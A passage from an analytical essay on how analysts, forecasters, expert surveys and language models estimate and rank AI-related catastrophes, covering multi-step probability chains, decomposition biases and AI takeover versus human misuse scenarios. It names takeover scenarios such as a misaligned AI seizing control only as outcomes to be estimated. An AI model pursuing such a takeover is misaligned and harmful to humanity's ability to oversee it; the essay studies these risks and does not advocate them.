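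The method goes wrong when the conditional probabilities are wrong or the chain leaves something out. The arithmetic isn't in dispute, and it doesn't require independence, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also notes.

### The dispute over Carlsmith's chain

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith had already warned about all three errors. He says he would add a percentage point or two to his 5% for catastrophes that don't fit his six steps. He also warns that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, so using fewer steps isn't automatically an improvement.

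Carlsmith's caution didn't satisfy Nate Soares. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. This is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that the multi-step format produced it.

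Carlsmith's three-step version gave slightly less risk than his six-step one, 4.6% instead of 5.1%. If he had drifted towards 50% on every step, it should have given about eight times as much. His 35% for the second of the three steps replaces two steps whose probabilities multiply to 32%, and his 20% for the third replaces three that multiply to 25%. This is weak evidence against such a drift, though, because he tried to keep his numbers consistent.

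Soares also tried both versions, without reconciling them. He got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, and he takes the drop as a sign that he makes the same mistake. But the drop is small compared with the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, which comes mostly from different views about AI. In the three-step version, Soares gives 95% to each of two steps that Carlsmith puts at 35% and 20%.

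Soares proposes writing a chain for survival as well as one for catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and take it seriously. A cautious person might put these at 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. The same caution that produces a low risk in Carlsmith's chain produces a 77.5% risk in this one.

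Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three conditions, since people might have less than 20 years and still succeed. The survival chain therefore treats helpful conditions as necessary, the same fault that critics find in catastrophe chains. Carlsmith adds that some outcomes do need many steps, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, just after you win the lottery. When one cause affects several steps, he suggests making it a separate step. In Silver's forecast, that step might have been whether Trump was a very effective campaigner.

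### Chains of unequal length

If two rival chains have different numbers of steps, habitually underestimating the probability of each step affects them unequally. Suppose one outcome requires seven steps and its rival requires three, and every step has a true probability of 90%, but an analyst estimates each at 80%.

| | True probability | Analyst's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Seven steps | 48% | 21% |
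| Three steps | 73% | 51% |
| Three-step outcome divided by seven-step outcome | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The seven-step outcome looks less likely relative to its rival only because someone described it in more detail. In general, if each estimate is c times the true probability, the ratio of an n-step product to an m-step product is c^(n−m) times its true value. Here c is 8/9 and there are four extra steps, so the ratio is 38% too low.

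This is enough to reverse an order. If the true probability of each of the rival's three steps were 75% instead of 90%, the rival would have a 42% chance, and the seven-step outcome, at 48%, would be more likely. Reducing each of these step probabilities by a further ninth would make the rival more likely again, at 30% against 21%.

The error can also make an estimate too high, because someone who avoids extreme probabilities overstates low ones. Six steps with a 10% chance each have a combined probability of one in a million, but if each is put at 20%, the result is 64 in a million. With n steps, this habit pulls the estimate towards 1 in 2^n from either side, so adding steps can make a very rare outcome look far too likely.

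### When splitting a question helps

People who judge a whole sequence at once tend to make the opposite mistake. Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973) describes an experiment in which people chose which of two events to bet on. One was drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, returning each marble before the next draw. The other was drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red. Most preferred the seven draws, although they succeed only 48% of the time. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, although the seven draws succeed 52% of the time.

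The participants seem to have judged each sequence by the chance of a single draw. They overestimated an outcome that needed every step and underestimated one that could happen in several ways. Multiplying removes that error when the probability of each step is known, as it was here. It can't correct errors in the estimated probabilities of the steps, which are Yudkowsky's concern. A person's direct estimate of a many-step outcome may therefore be too high while the product of their estimates for each step is too low.

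Whether splitting helps depends on the question. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong (1994) collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems with known answers. Breaking a problem into factors and multiplying them improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme and very uncertain number, but often made estimates worse for other problems. In a reanalysis of two earlier studies, splitting helped on nine extreme problems but not on six ordinary ones.

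This supports using chains for the number of civilizations in the galaxy, which could be anything from far below one to millions. It gives less support to using them for AI catastrophe, because many people who estimate the risk directly get answers between 1% and 90%, which aren't extreme in this sense. The experiments also asked about quantities that researchers could look up, and their results may not apply to events that have never happened.

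### Routes left out and routes added

A chain describes one route to an outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki show what else the total has to include. If C is a catastrophe caused by AI and E is a permanent loss such as extinction, then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E and not C).

The last term covers losses without the catastrophe, such as people slowly and permanently losing their influence over society. Leaving it out means assuming it is zero. In the worked ranking, AI takeover leads by 2.5 percentage points, so the order would reverse only if unlisted routes added over 2.5 points more to the probability of a seizure of power than to that of an AI takeover.

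Sienicki and Sienicki also object to multiplying every factor that seems relevant, such as an AI's capability, autonomy and access to outside systems. If any of these is zero, so is the product, which is correct only for a route that requires that factor. An AI needs some autonomy to take over, but a person can misuse an AI that has almost none. An analyst who included the same autonomy factor in both products would make misuse look too unlikely, and would then wrongly cancel the factor when comparing the two.

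People are bad at noticing missing routes, even when a list includes a catch-all category for them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), using a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The full diagram had seven branches, including a last one for "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of failures in each branch. A second group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism.

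The group with the full diagram gave those three branches 39% of failures and "all other problems" 7.8%. With the three branches removed, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose to only 14%, and most of the difference went to the remaining named branches. Experienced mechanics did better but still gave "all other problems" only about half the share it should have had. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that dividing one branch into two made people consider that kind of problem more important.

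Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, later tested three explanations for this effect and found that the main one was that causes missing from the diagram don't readily come to mind. Unclear categories made the problem worse, but beliefs about the diagram's credibility explained none of it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they also adjusted too little.

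Dividing an outcome into steps that must all happen tends to lower its estimate, while dividing it into alternative routes tends to raise it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a forum post by TFD, describes the second effect. Someone who slightly overestimates each of many routes and adds them up will greatly overestimate the total. Suppose people could use AI to seize power by five separate routes, each with a true probability of 0.4%, for a total of 2.0%. If an analyst puts each at 1%, the total becomes 5%, which moves this outcome from below an AI takeover at 4.5% to above it. If two routes can happen together, adding their probabilities also counts the overlap twice.

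### Two AI estimates with different structures

Changing the structure of an AI chain can change the result even when its inputs stay the same. Carlsmith's chain includes the difficulty of alignment, but it doesn't allow for someone solving alignment while the other steps are still under way. The essayist who surveyed 42 people about AI risk later used their answers in a second model, which turned the chain into a race between a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, an unrelated catastrophe, and a solution to alignment. In each of thousands of runs, the essayist drew a time for every step and recorded which of the three outcomes came first.

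The risk from uncontrolled AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The size of the fall depends on the strong assumption that alignment is solved all at once and reduces the risk to zero. The essayist concedes that progress probably won't happen that way. Partial solutions could make the reduction smaller, or make some of it happen earlier.

Allowing for such a race would affect rival outcomes differently. If the same reduction applied to the worked ranking, takeover by AI would fall from 4.5% to 3.1%. Seizure of power by people would stay at 2.0% or rise, since an aligned AI can still serve someone who wants power. If it stayed at 2.0%, takeover would be 1.6 times as likely as seizure, down from 2.3 times. The order would have reversed if takeover had originally been less than about 1.5 times as likely.

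In another case, an estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in a year, mostly because its author changed how they adjusted the product. The author began with 11 claims, such as that advanced AI is far off or that a rogue AI would spare us. Anyone who thinks AI won't cause a catastrophe has to accept at least one of them. The author gave each claim a probability and multiplied together the chances that each was false. Before the adjustment, the product was 37.5% in the first year and 42.2% in the second.

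In the first year, the author then cut the result more than tenfold for three general reasons. Earlier predictions of doom had failed, skilled forecasters gave much lower numbers, and AI developers and officials didn't seem alarmed. A year later the author rejected the first and third reasons and kept the forecasters, with a weight of 60%. Their median was 0.88%, so the new estimate was

0.4 × 42.2% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.4%.

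Under the old adjustment, the second year's 42.2% would have become about 4%. The new answers to the 11 questions therefore account for less than one percentage point of the rise, and the new adjustment for the rest. The author calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given 9%, and a weight of 40% would have given 26%.

A long chain also needn't give a low number. The 11 steps multiply to 42%, which takes an average of about 92.5% per step, so high probabilities clearly weren't avoided. But the product is very sensitive to small changes in that average, and at 87.5% per step it would be 23%.

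### Making rival chains comparable

One precaution is to describe both outcomes in equal detail. If one chain has separate steps for attempting to take power and for keeping it, so should the other. When both chains have the same number of steps and the analyst understates every step by the same proportion, the errors cancel when one product is divided by the other. Likewise, an analyst who searches for five ways people could seize power should look as hard for ways an AI could.

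Splitting both outcomes into the same number of steps doesn't help someone who puts every step at 50%. If the analyst at the start of this section also splits b, the probability that people use an obedient AI to seize power, into four steps of 50%, then a and b both become 6.25%. Seizure still ranks as more likely, but only because the mean chance of obedience is 55%. The estimates of a and b no longer contain any information about whether an AI or a person would find it easier to take power.

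When several structures seem reasonable, an analyst can calculate both outcomes under each and weight the results. The weights below are invented. The third structure assigns 1% to each of the five routes.

| Structure | Weight | Takeover by AI | Seizure by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chains | 50% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Someone may solve alignment first | 30% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Five routes to seizure | 20% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
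| Weighted average | | 4.1% | 2.6% |

If the other two structures keep the same relative weights, takeover stays ahead unless the third has a weight of more than about 80%. This threshold is more useful than the averages, because readers are more likely to agree that a weight is below 80% than that it is exactly 20%. The weights can't account for a structure that nobody has thought of, and the car experiment suggests that adding a row for "other" would not be enough.

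Estimating each outcome directly provides another check. Direct estimates of many-step outcomes may be too high and products too low, so an order that holds under both methods is unlikely to come from either bias alone. If the two methods disagree, the analyst can work out how much the factors would have to change to match the direct estimate. Suppose someone's direct estimate for an AI takeover is 10%, but the chain gives 4.5%. Raising all three factors by about 30% would close the gap. The chance that someone builds capable AI would go from 67.5% to 88%, the chance that it disobeys from 45% to 59%, and the chance that a disobedient AI takes over from 14.9% to 19%. Someone who finds those figures too high has a reason to lower the direct estimate. It is best to make the direct estimate first, so that the chain doesn't influence it.

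## Whether experts, forecasters and language models agree on the order

When people estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, without a chain of factors, their answers often differ tenfold or more, but they may still rank catastrophes in the same order. If one person's figures are all ten times another's, the difference is a shared factor and doesn't change the ranking. Several groups have now estimated the probabilities of more than one catastrophe, so we can check how often their rankings agree.

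### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. Eighty-nine of them were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions up to two years ahead. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, existential risk in general or related subjects. Participants first made estimates alone, then joined teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their estimates. The organizers offered money for persuasive arguments. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, they also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

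In the tournament, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive. The medians below come from three summaries of the results: one on AI by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* by Bridget Williams and the institute.

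| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 |

The experts' probabilities of extinction from AI and from nuclear weapons are each between seven and eight times the superforecasters'. Because the factor is nearly the same for both risks, both groups consider AI a little over five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

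The groups disagree on the rest of the order. Superforecasters think a nuclear catastrophe is nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while by the experts' median estimates an AI catastrophe is 1.5 times as likely as a nuclear one. The groups also disagree about whether nuclear weapons or pathogens are more likely to cause extinction.

The pathogen figures are the least reliable in the table. To avoid spreading dangerous ideas, the organizers left these questions out of the main tournament and asked them in separate surveys, without discussion. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. Williams and the institute write that every group, including the experts on each subject, considered pathogens the least likely of the three to cause extinction. That doesn't fit the medians of 1.01% for pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear weapons.

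Another problem with the experts' column is that each row comes from different people. About 30 AI experts supplied the AI figures, and 13 nuclear experts supplied the nuclear ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and disease. If the AI experts were simply gloomier than the nuclear experts, AI would rank higher for that reason alone. Comparing the two groups' medians is like drawing a shared factor separately for each chain. The equivalent of paired sampling would be to count how many individuals put AI above nuclear weapons.

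Other experts' answers about nuclear weapons offer a partial check. Fifteen specialists in existential risk gave a median of 7.24% for a nuclear catastrophe, and 45 experts from other fields gave 8%, so the catastrophe estimate hardly depends on which experts give it. For extinction from nuclear weapons, the same groups gave 0.7% and 0.19%, both far below the 3% that AI experts gave for extinction from AI.

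### Earlier deadlines and worse outcomes

Whether AI ranks above nuclear weapons also depends on the deadline. The next table shows each group's median for AI divided by its median for nuclear weapons, so AI ranks higher where the ratio is above 1.

| Deadline | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
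| 2050 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 2100 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters consider a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe by 2030, probably because countries already have thousands of nuclear weapons, while AI that could kill a tenth of humanity might not exist by then. In the forecasts for 2050, only the experts reverse the order, so a claim that experts consider AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons is incomplete without a date.

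Dividing the probability of extinction by that of a catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone. For superforecasters, this is about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons. For the experts, it is 25% and 7%. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander suggests that the chance is higher for AI because an AI could hunt down survivors, while some people on remote islands would survive a nuclear war.

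Both groups think AI is a little over five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but they disagree about the two steps whose ratios multiply to give that figure. Superforecasters think AI is about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe is almost ten times as likely to lead to extinction. The experts put these ratios at 1.5 and 3.6.

### Whether later evidence favours either group

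Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of argument.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But the groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and participants' accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-term risk, so their record so far gives little reason to prefer one group's order.

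The surprises about AI could reverse the superforecasters' order for catastrophe, since that would happen if their AI figure were too low by a factor of 1.9. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and at 1% assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. If their figure for an AI catastrophe rose in the same proportion, it would be 9.5%, well above their 4% for nuclear weapons. Alexander made a smaller adjustment, based on how far estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus had risen since 2022, which raised the superforecasters' figure to about 5%, still enough to reverse the order. However, when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most of them kept their original numbers.

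The estimates may have depended as much on who took part as on what they knew. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community with a long-standing concern about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Alexander quotes one superforecaster who noticed nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. Attracting people worried about AI in particular could change the order of the estimates, whereas a selection effect that raised them all alike would not.

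The Forecasting Research Institute's later studies don't settle the order either, because each covers a single kind of risk. One brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The other, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters about human-caused epidemics.

### Asking for shares instead of probabilities

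A person's estimates for several AI catastrophes share one factor, C, which is that person's probability that any AI catastrophe happens. One can remove C by asking people to assume that a catastrophe has happened and divide 100% among the ways it could have happened. A scenario's probability is its share multiplied by C.

An online survey of AI safety and governance researchers used this method in August 2020. Of the 135 people invited, 75 replied. They divided the probability of an existential catastrophe among "other scenarios" and five named ones:

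- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- Several AI systems that have accidentally learned to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between people far worse.
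- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

No clear order emerged. The median for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" got 20%. Many respondents thought some scenarios much more likely than others, but they disagreed about which, so the medians came out similar. Nearly two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the six options, while every option had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

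Grouping the scenarios does produce an order. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. But a group with more named scenarios has an advantage, as Fischhoff and colleagues found when they split a branch of their car diagram, and asking for shares doesn't remove that advantage.

Averaging shares across people can reverse the order of the probabilities. For example, one person might put C at 50% while two others put it at 2%.

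| | C | Share for takeover | Share for misuse | Probability of takeover | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 50% | 80% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Each of two others | 2% | 20% | 80% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Average of all three | 18% | 40% | 60% | 13.6% | 4.4% |

Misuse has the larger average share, but takeover has the larger average probability. If all three people are equally credible, averaging the probabilities gives the right order. A catastrophe would be far more likely if the pessimist were right, so learning that one had happened should shift belief towards the pessimist's account of its cause. An ordinary average of shares leaves out that shift, so it is reliable only if people's views about the size of the risk are unrelated to their views about its causes.

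### A ranking of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent ranking. It used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual and then assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

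The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues give 95% intervals for four of these averages. All four overlap, but as with the hydrogen and combustion cars, overlap alone doesn't settle whether two averages differ. The interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, while false information averages 12.8%, with an interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. If the errors in these two averages are independent and roughly normal, one can be over 99% confident that such experts put dangerous capabilities higher on average. The same comparison gives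 about 80% for dangerous capabilities over centralization of power, and 55% over weapons and cyberattacks. These percentages describe confidence about what experts think on average, and the experts could all be wrong.

The order also changes with the question. Environmental harm isn't among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but with practical efforts it ties with the two highest risks in the table at 12%. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, but it was 20th by severity. This may be partly because experts chose their main concerns from the whole list but rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so the severity ranking, like the tournament's, partly compares different panels.

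Several of the categories aren't rival outcomes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping someone make a bioweapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons. Competition is more a cause of other catastrophes than an outcome itself. The categories closest to the worked ranking's takeover by AI and seizure of power by people are misaligned AI and centralization of power, which are about a percentage point apart. But centralization of power includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which can happen without anyone seizing power.

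The threshold for a catastrophe was also low, at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The tournament's threshold was roughly 800 million deaths, which partly explains why its AI experts gave only a 0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030.

### What 241 language models answered

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a question taken from a survey of AI researchers. Kauk ran each model five times at each of its reasoning settings.

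The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question gave a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Each model also chose the most likely main cause from four options. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of the answers, competitive pressure 10%, organizational failure 1% and malicious use almost none.

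The 88% is the share of answers that named loss of control, so it doesn't show how much more likely the models consider it than the other causes. If every model gave loss of control a 40% chance of being the main cause and the other three options 20% each, all the answers would name loss of control. The options also overlap, since competition can lead a company to deploy an AI that it then can't control. Kauk's prompt stated that the causes can interact and asked for the most important driver.

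The question also favours loss of control. Like Bales's definition of an AI takeover, it leaves out most human dictatorships, so the answers can't be used to rank takeover by AI against seizure of power by people.

Different definitions may also explain why experts and models appear to disagree about misuse.

| Source | Outcome | AI pursuing the wrong goals | People misusing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
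| 2020 survey | Existential catastrophe | 50% of the probability, over three scenarios | 10% to 12.5% of the probability |
| Saeri and colleagues | At least a million deaths or similar harm within five years | about 17% | 21% for weapons and cyberattacks |
| Kauk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 88% of answers | almost no answers |

Misuse ranks highest when the outcome is least severe. That fits the tournament, in which superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a cause of catastrophe but below it as a cause of extinction. A person with a weapon can kill a million people, but ending human control of the future may require something that keeps acting after the attack.

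### How much agreement is worth

Kauk doesn't treat the 241 answers as independent judgments. The models probably learned from much of the same text, which may include the survey question and published answers to it. The explanations for 18% of the answers referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. The way developers train models to behave well may also make the answers more similar. Models released after early March 2026 agree more closely than older ones, as one would expect if they share more of their training data or methods.

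Kauk does find two patterns that averaging human opinion wouldn't obviously produce. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the models' stated ranges. Kauk considers whether newer models' estimates might reflect some knowledge of their own abilities, but concludes that the results don't show this.

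A standard formula shows how much shared sources matter. If n judges make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at 0.1, the 241 models are worth fewer than ten independent judges, and with ρ at 0.5 they are worth two. The narrow spread of their answers can't show that ρ is low, because an error they all share moves every answer by the same amount.

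The same applies to agreement on an order. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of ranking two outcomes correctly, and neither order was more likely beforehand. If five independent judges all agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)^5, or 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. If all five are repeating one source, the probability is only 70%. If the judges were equally likely beforehand to be independent or to be repeating one source, the probability is 74%. This is much nearer the lower figure because unanimous agreement makes a common source more likely.

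Superforecasters and experts in the tournament agreed that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. Their agreement is better evidence than the language models' agreement about causes, because the two groups had different backgrounds, differed more than sevenfold about the size of both risks, and resisted each other's arguments for four months. But they weren't fully independent, since they worked in the same teams and had read many of the same arguments about AI.
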